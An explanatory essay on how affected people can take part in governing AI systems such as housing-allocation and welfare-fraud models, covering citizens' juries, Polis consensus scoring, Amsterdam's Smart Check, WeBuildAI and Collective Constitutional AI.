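A citizens' jury suits questions that concern the whole public, such as whether a city should rank housing applicants by computer at all. The organiser invites a few thousand residents at random and selects perhaps 24 of those who accept, so that their ages, incomes and districts roughly match the city's. Over several days, the jurors question experts and affected people, discuss the arguments and write recommendations. The city then replies in public. Unlike a survey, a jury gives people time to discuss the question and change their minds.

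Paying 24 jurors €120 a day for four days would cost €11,520. Facilitators, rooms, childcare and interpreters could easily cost several times as much. The city chooses the question, and if it asks how the model should rank people, the jurors may never discuss whether it should rank them at all. The rules can prevent this by letting jurors change the question.

Random selection is fair to residents in general but can leave out the people the system affects most. If 2% of residents are waiting for a flat, a jury of 24 has a 62% chance of including none of them (0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.62). The organiser can reserve six seats for applicants and fill them by lot from the waiting list. The other jurors would then have to explain their views to people affected by the result.

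### Panels with a veto and community ownership

A jury disbands after it reports, but developers may update the model every few months. A standing panel could monitor the model for as long as the city uses it. A panel with a veto would have delegated power on Arnstein's ladder. The city would need a written agreement on which changes require the panel's consent, what information members receive, how soon they must decide, and how they are chosen and replaced.

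A veto can also keep a bad rule in place. If the office discovers that the model undercounts disability and the panel meets only once a month, applicants could suffer from the error for weeks. The agreement should let the office stop the model at once and require the panel's consent only before a changed version is used. Panel members may also grow close to the officials they meet every month, which is a reason for fixed terms. If the law makes the city council responsible for housing, the council may be unable to give the panel the final decision, but it could still promise to vote in public and give reasons whenever it overrules the panel.

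When a community owns an AI system, its members can make decisions about it without having to persuade somebody else. Delgado and colleagues mention groups of African language-technology researchers and of queer AI researchers who design and evaluate systems for their own communities. A housing cooperative could do the same for its flats. Its members would form a legal body, decide what the system is for, control the data, and hire developers or train their own.

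They would also have to pay for maintenance and security every year, and a large donor could gain much of the influence the members wanted. The few members who understand the software may make most of the decisions. Ownership also does not prevent mistakes, so a family that its own cooperative wrongly ranks last still needs an overseer who can catch the error, and somewhere to appeal. Delgado and colleagues do not treat ownership as the right goal for every project. It would make little sense for the city's waiting list, because the applicants do not own the flats.

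### How Polis combines opinions

A group of 5,000 households is too large to talk until its members understand one another, as a panel of 12 can. Polis, an online tool, lets large numbers of people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The software then groups voters who tend to vote alike. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes this grouping as a way to show people where they differ and where they agree.

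To find statements with support in every group, Polis calculates a score called group-informed consensus. For each group, it takes the number of people who agree, adds one, and divides by the number of votes plus two. It then multiplies the results:

score = (a₁ + 1)/(n₁ + 2) × (a₂ + 1)/(n₂ + 2) × …

Here a is the number of agreements in a group and n is the number of votes. The additions matter most when few people have voted. A group with no votes counts as half in agreement, and a group in which all three voters agree counts as four-fifths in agreement rather than unanimous.

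Suppose the housing applicants form two groups of 100 voters each:

| Statement | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time should count most | 95 | 30 | 125 | 0.94 × 0.30 ≈ 0.29 |
| The office should explain every refusal by phone | 60 | 60 | 120 | 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.36 |

The statement about phone calls scores higher although fewer people support it. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the score is designed to counter the "tyranny of the majority", since even a small group can keep a statement's score low by uniting against it.

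According to the same page, the result depends heavily on how the software draws the groups. If it had sorted the same 200 people differently, without any change in their votes, the 125 supporters of waiting time might have split into 63 and 62. If support for the phone calls had stayed at 60 in each group, the waiting-time statement would then have scored about 0.39 and ranked above the calls. An organiser should therefore check whether the top statements stay on top under other reasonable groupings.

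Another problem is that the score treats "pass" votes like disagreement, as a contributor pointed out in a discussion on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A group in which 60 people agree and 40 are undecided gets the same score as one in which 60 agree and 40 are firmly opposed.

The score also protects groups that vote differently, who are not necessarily the people most at risk. In a hypothetical vote, 2,000 people fall into two equal groups, with 25 wheelchair users in each. All 50 wheelchair users oppose a statement that 80% of the other voters support. The statement scores about 0.61, compared with 0.64 if they had voted like everyone else, so their objection barely lowers the score. To see it, the office would have to look at their votes separately, which it can do only if voters are willing to reveal that they use a wheelchair.

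Polis ranks statements, but it does not determine how much agreement is enough. A speech about Polis in the transcript archive SayIt describes a stricter rule for two groups, under which a statement needs as many votes as there are people in the larger group plus half of the smaller one. If the groups make up 60% and 40% of voters, a statement needs 80% support. With two equal groups it needs 75%, and neither of the housing statements would pass.

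### Who speaks for the affected?

Housing applicants disagree with one another for good reasons. If the model gives more weight to children, families move up the list and single disabled people move down. A families' association can speak with authority about overcrowded flats, but the office should not take its approval as the consent of everyone on the list.

Organisations bring experience, and their staff can attend meetings that a single parent cannot. The office can judge whether an organisation represents anyone by asking how it chooses its leaders, when it last asked its members about the issue, and who disagreed. Choosing applicants by lot makes it harder for the office to handpick them, but these applicants are accountable to nobody and may know only their own case. It makes sense to include both organisations and applicants chosen by lot, and to publish a list of the groups that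 had no one to speak for them.

Some researchers use models in place of people. One person interviewed by Delgado and colleagues had participants train models to make decisions for them, because nobody can vote a hundred times a day on where resources should go. This is defensible for routine choices like those the participants have already made, as long as they can inspect and correct their models. But nobody can learn from a model that a participant has since changed their mind or objects to the whole scheme. Other researchers use language models to generate the answers typical users might give. These answers may help to test a questionnaire, but they should not count as participation because no affected person gave them.

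### Payment

Officials and consultants earn their salary while they attend a workshop, but a cleaner who takes an afternoon off to join them may lose half a day's wages. If the office doesn't pay participants, it will mostly hear from people with spare time. Paying 12 panel members €25 an hour to meet for three hours on ten evenings a year would cost €9,000, or €750 a member, plus travel, childcare and interpreters.

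A fee for taking part may reduce a claimant's benefits, so the office has to check this before inviting her. Someone who needs the €750 may also hesitate to annoy the people who pay it. The office can reduce that pressure by paying members for attending, whatever they say, and by having another organisation appoint them for a term that the office cannot cut short.

### People whom nobody can reach

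Some people cannot take part even if the office pays them well. An interviewee who worked on social welfare told Delgado and colleagues that children had a stake in the system but no legal capacity to decide. Other people have no internet access, do not speak the language, or avoid officials because they fear losing their right to stay in the country. The office can meet some of them through food banks, doctors or legal advice centres and let them speak anonymously. For young children it may have to rely on parents and independent children's advocates, whose interests and opinions can differ from the child's.

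People who will apply next year do not yet know that the model concerns them. Past applicants in similar circumstances are a reasonable substitute, and running the model on old case files can show how it would have ranked people who never came to a meeting.

Nobody can know before launch which households the model will wrongly move down the list. The office could arrange in advance to interview a random sample of households that have dropped sharply, say six months after launch, while it can still change the rules without breaking a long contract.

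## What has participation changed in practice?

Affected people have changed details of AI systems more often than they have stopped an organisation from using one. They have persuaded a city to remove data from a fraud model, built the rules of a prototype and supplied a principle for a commercial chatbot. In the clearest example of people halting a system, they were workers whose employer had a legal duty to consult them. Studies of participation often report that people felt more trust afterwards, but people can feel heard without influencing anything. A change to a system, a rule or a decision to deploy is better evidence that participation had an effect.

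### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every application for welfare and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening, in the hope of investigating fewer people and finding more mistakes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the city followed nearly all the usual advice on responsible AI and still failed.

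In autumn 2021, city employees presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council thought treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. It also called the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. For every 1,000 applicants, the city would risk-score 970 honest people to find 30 dishonest ones. The city could answer that caseworkers already looked at all 1,000, but checking someone's paperwork is arguably less intrusive than comparing her with people the city investigated in the past.

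The developers removed age and several other variables on the council's advice, but the city still tried the model on real applicants. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group. But its objections were specific, and its worry about discrimination proved justified.

The developers had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. When they tested it in May 2022, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. How unfair it looked depended on the measure, as these figures from Lighthouse Reports for the first model show:

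| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first two measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The city decided to equalise the first measure so that every group would be equally burdened by needless investigations. This choice is reasonable, but it is a value judgement, and people who have been investigated have at least as good a claim to make it as data scientists. The developers then gave some past cases more weight than others in the training data. This removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants but widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

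In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and the bias reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The journalists found that it led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at picking the right applications, but the city reported that it appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false alarms. Lighthouse Reports points out that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. It also thinks the city could easily have reduced the number of flags by requiring a higher risk score. The bias would have been harder to fix, and the city admitted that it could not rule out discrimination.

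Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

It is hard to say how much credit the benefit recipients deserve for this. According to the city, citizen participation played a "crucial role" in the model's development, and the city council's concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. But the decision came 20 months after the advice, and the immediate reason for stopping was the pilot's results. Hans de Zwart, an outside expert, had also just advised the city to end the project. The recipients certainly changed the list of variables, and they may also have made it politically harder to continue after a bad result.

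Members of the Participation Council and other advocates had asked most of all for benefits that kept up with the cost of living, less paperwork and less distrust. They did not get these, and a better fraud model could not have provided them. The city returned to screening by caseworkers, although its own tests had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024.

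### WeBuildAI and the food charity

In Amsterdam the recipients commented on a model that others had built, whereas the participants in WeBuildAI made the rules themselves. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to shelters, food pantries and similar organisations. Its staff assigned donations by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

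Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, recruited 23 staff members, donors, volunteers and employees of recipient organisations. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organisations should get a donation, given facts such as the driving time, the local poverty rate and the weeks since the last donation. Software learned a model of each person's preferences from the answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule and then choose whichever of the two represented them better. Of the 15 who completed every session, ten preferred the learned model.

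For each donation, each participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a points system combines the rankings. With three candidates, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. Suppose one model ranks a school first, a shelter second and a pantry third, while another ranks the shelter first, the pantry second and the school third. The shelter wins with three points, ahead of the school with two and the pantry with one. A staff member sees the highest-ranked organisations, with the reasons, and makes the final decision.

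Lee and colleagues tested the combined algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all. The index was 68 under the staff's decisions and 42 under the algorithm. The half of the organisations that received the fewest donations got about 20% of the total under the algorithm, instead of 5%. The typical trip was also slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

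These are good results, but they compare an algorithm with busy employees, so they can't show that participation made the difference. An algorithm that experts designed alone might have done as well. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes one that a similar service in Indiana began using in April 2024. Psomas had also worked on WeBuildAI, but this time the researchers chose the rule through mathematical proofs and simulations. The rule chooses between the food bank nearest the driver's starting point and the one nearest the destination, picking whichever has received less food for the people it serves. In simulations, this spread food almost evenly and lengthened drivers' trips by an average of 12%. The two projects used different data and measures, so we can't tell which rule is better.

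WeBuildAI seems not to have lasted in its original form. *The urban right to AI* (2026) lists its outcome as a prototype. The charity's current platform, Food Rescue Hero, suggests recipients partly by how long they have waited since their last donation, a factor WeBuildAI also used. Ridge, in *people over algorithms putting human expertise at the heart of smart tech*, reports that the organisations that used to receive least have received twice as many deliveries since the feature launched. She does not mention the participants' models, so the overlap may come from the project or just be common sense.

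One employee, who had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, did learn from the volunteers' models that many did not. The charity still learns from volunteers, in a simpler way. Raman, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *RescueLens*, built a tool that the charity has used since May 2025 to sort volunteers' comments after each trip. It finds 96% of the problems they report, though about three in ten of its alerts are false alarms. It also suggests which donors to contact and which directions to correct. Commenting gives volunteers no say over who gets the food, but it can lead to fixes week after week, which a one-year research project could not offer.

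Neither project gave the people who eat the food a direct say. Lee and colleagues left them out partly because the charity had no contact details for them and partly because these people rarely knew how the service worked. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

### A public constitution for a language model

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried participation on a much larger scale. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. For a project called Collective Constitutional AI, the two organisations asked about 1,000 American adults to help write one. A survey company recruited them to roughly match the population by age, gender, income and region.

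The participants used Polis, an online voting tool, to submit 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The submitted statements received an average of 34 votes each, so most participants never saw most of them. The researchers removed unsuitable statements, selected those with support in both of the opinion groups Polis found, and merged and reworded them into principles.

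About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's put more emphasis on balanced, objective information and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do instead of what it should avoid. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared two models, one trained on each constitution. They did equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability. On contentious topics, it more often recast the question positively than refused to answer.

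This is the closest any of these projects comes to a fair comparison, because the two models differed mainly in their constitutions. But it can't show that the public's involvement reduced the bias, since positively worded principles from experts might have had the same effect. A third model, trained on principles that experts had written in the public's style, could have separated the effect of the wording from that of public involvement. *C3AI* (2025) adds that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle in its constitution.

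*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the result as a step towards more democratic AI but objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly right, because Polis favours statements that every opinion group supports. However, this would not have protected the wheelchair users in the earlier example.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from the public exercise. The rest of the public's text remained an experiment. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution written by its own staff, who had sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. The company did not describe a public vote on it.

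In 2025, OpenAI tried a different method, asking more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers to sensitive questions. It compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and reported that August that people mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined or postponed others. This affected company policy more directly than most of Anthropic's experiment did, but OpenAI wrote the proposals and decided which to accept. Both companies' efforts were what Arnstein calls consultation.

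A sample of the general public may also be a poor guide to what the people most affected think. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of AI in welfare decisions in which people who received no benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when rewarded for realistic guesses.

### A works council that stopped a rollout

Workers can have a stronger position if the law makes an employer wait for their opinion. In France, an employer must consult its works council, an elected body that represents staff, before introducing important new technology. One company began piloting several AI tools before its council had given an opinion. The council sued, and in February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered the company to suspend the tools until the consultation was complete and awarded the council €5,000 in damages.

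The company argued that it was only experimenting, but the judge treated the pilot as the start of deployment because the staff concerned were already using the tools, at least in part. Such a rule would have helped Amsterdam's benefit recipients a lot, since they objected a year before the city's pilot began. But the French council won only a delay, because it has no veto. The company could switch the tools back on once it had heard the council's opinion.

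Workers who can strike may win more than people who cannot. Hollywood's screenwriters stopped work for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The resulting three-year agreement lets a writer use AI with the studio's consent but forbids studios from requiring it. Because the studios needed their scripts, the writers had leverage that welfare applicants lack, and they did not have to persuade anyone that their view of the technology was correct.

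### Participation as cover

The sociologist Mona Sloane and colleagues argue in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022) that organisations can use participation to make their systems look legitimate, a practice the paper calls "participation washing". *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) summarises the charge that designers benefit at participants' expense and manufacture consent for undemocratic decisions.

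The human overseers of Allegheny County's child protection tool performed fairly well, but the county did worse on participation. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examined the official documents about the tool and found that the "external stakeholders" they named were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Researchers had separately recorded objections from affected families, but no official document mentions them, even as objections the county considered and rejected. A reader of the documents could easily conclude that the county had consulted everyone it needed to.

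Amsterdam is a less clear case. In its account of the project, the city praises citizen participation even though the participants told it to abandon the project, but it also states their advice plainly, so readers can judge. Other organisations could also publish what participants asked for, what changed and what the organisation refused. This would not give participants more power, but it would make it harder to present their attendance as approval.

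Sloane and colleagues' criticism is a good reason to settle in advance what participants can change and whether they can say no, but it does not justify leaving people out. The council's advice led to the removal of age from Smart Check, and without a consultation the variable might have stayed in.

### Unpaid work and unequal power

Participation also takes work, and people other than the participants may get the benefit. Abeba Birhane and colleagues warn in *Power to the People?* (2022) that organisations can co-opt participation, and they ask who should mainly benefit from it. The risk is greatest when "participation" means supplying or labelling training data for a company that then owns the product.

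Most of the 37 participatory AI projects that Kim and colleagues reviewed recruited people who would use the system or people who created data for it. They less often recruited people the system would make decisions about. Researchers usually chose whom to approach, and many projects did not document how they chose.

Pay reflects the same imbalance. WeBuildAI offered participants $10 an hour, while Kim and colleagues gave the AI researchers they interviewed a $50 gift card for an hour. The studies took place years apart and had different budgets, but what food-pantry workers know about hunger was surely worth more than a fifth as much as what researchers know about recruitment.

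Paying contributors more would not settle who controls the result. Birhane and colleagues describe a more equal arrangement at Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. Community members recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days to help build speech recognition for their language, and the broadcaster kept control of the recordings. The contributors were still doing work to build an AI system, but their own community could decide who used it. Such control is much harder to arrange for benefit claimants, who do not own the welfare office or its data.

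### One model for everyone

Smart Check had 15 variables and served one city, so a local council could ask for a variable to be removed. A general language model has no such list, and the same model may draft letters for a housing office, answer a patient's questions and help a journalist. Harini Suresh and colleagues argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024) that this breadth makes meaningful participation difficult. Developers cannot foresee every use, and people can say little about how a model will affect them until they know how it will be used. Large consultations therefore tend to produce general principles. "Be fair" would get wide support, but it would not help the housing office decide how to weigh a disability against ten years of waiting.

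Suresh and colleagues propose a "subfloor", a layer between the general model and each application. People in a field such as health care, finance or journalism would develop shared data, technical tools and rules for it. Patients' groups, for instance, could help write tests that any medical chatbot must pass. A clinic could then build on this shared work, and patients would be discussing situations they know.

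The proposal is sensible but leaves the model's developer in charge of the bottom layer. If a patients' group finds a fault that only retraining can fix, it has to persuade a company that serves millions of other customers. Local people can still influence much of how the model is used without changing the model itself. A city's tenants could object to using the model to rank applicants, limit the data it receives or insist that an official speak to every family before refusing its application. To do this, they need power over the city much more than the developer's cooperation.

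### The missing comparisons

Nobody has shown how much better or worse AI systems turn out when affected people take part. *The Right to AI* (2025) suggests comparing participatory with non-participatory systems on fairness, transparency and community trust. The comparison should also count wrongful decisions and complaints, because a well-run workshop can raise trust in a system that is no more accurate than before.

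A fair trial of participation would give both groups the same budget. Suppose 20 cities plan to buy similar housing models. Half of them, chosen at random, pay a panel of applicants to help set the rules, and the others spend the same sum on expert testing. After two years, researchers who do not know which approach each city took check a sample of refusals. Twenty cities would be enough to detect only a large difference, but even that would be more than anyone knows now. The trial should also count the cities that decided not to use a model, since studies of finished systems leave them out.

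Lighthouse Reports compared Amsterdam's Smart Check model before and after the developers reweighted the data, but its published comparison does not isolate the effect of the changes the Participation Council had asked for. Amsterdam could check this at little cost by running the model on the same old applications with and without the disputed variables, and counting how many people of each age it would have wrongly flagged.
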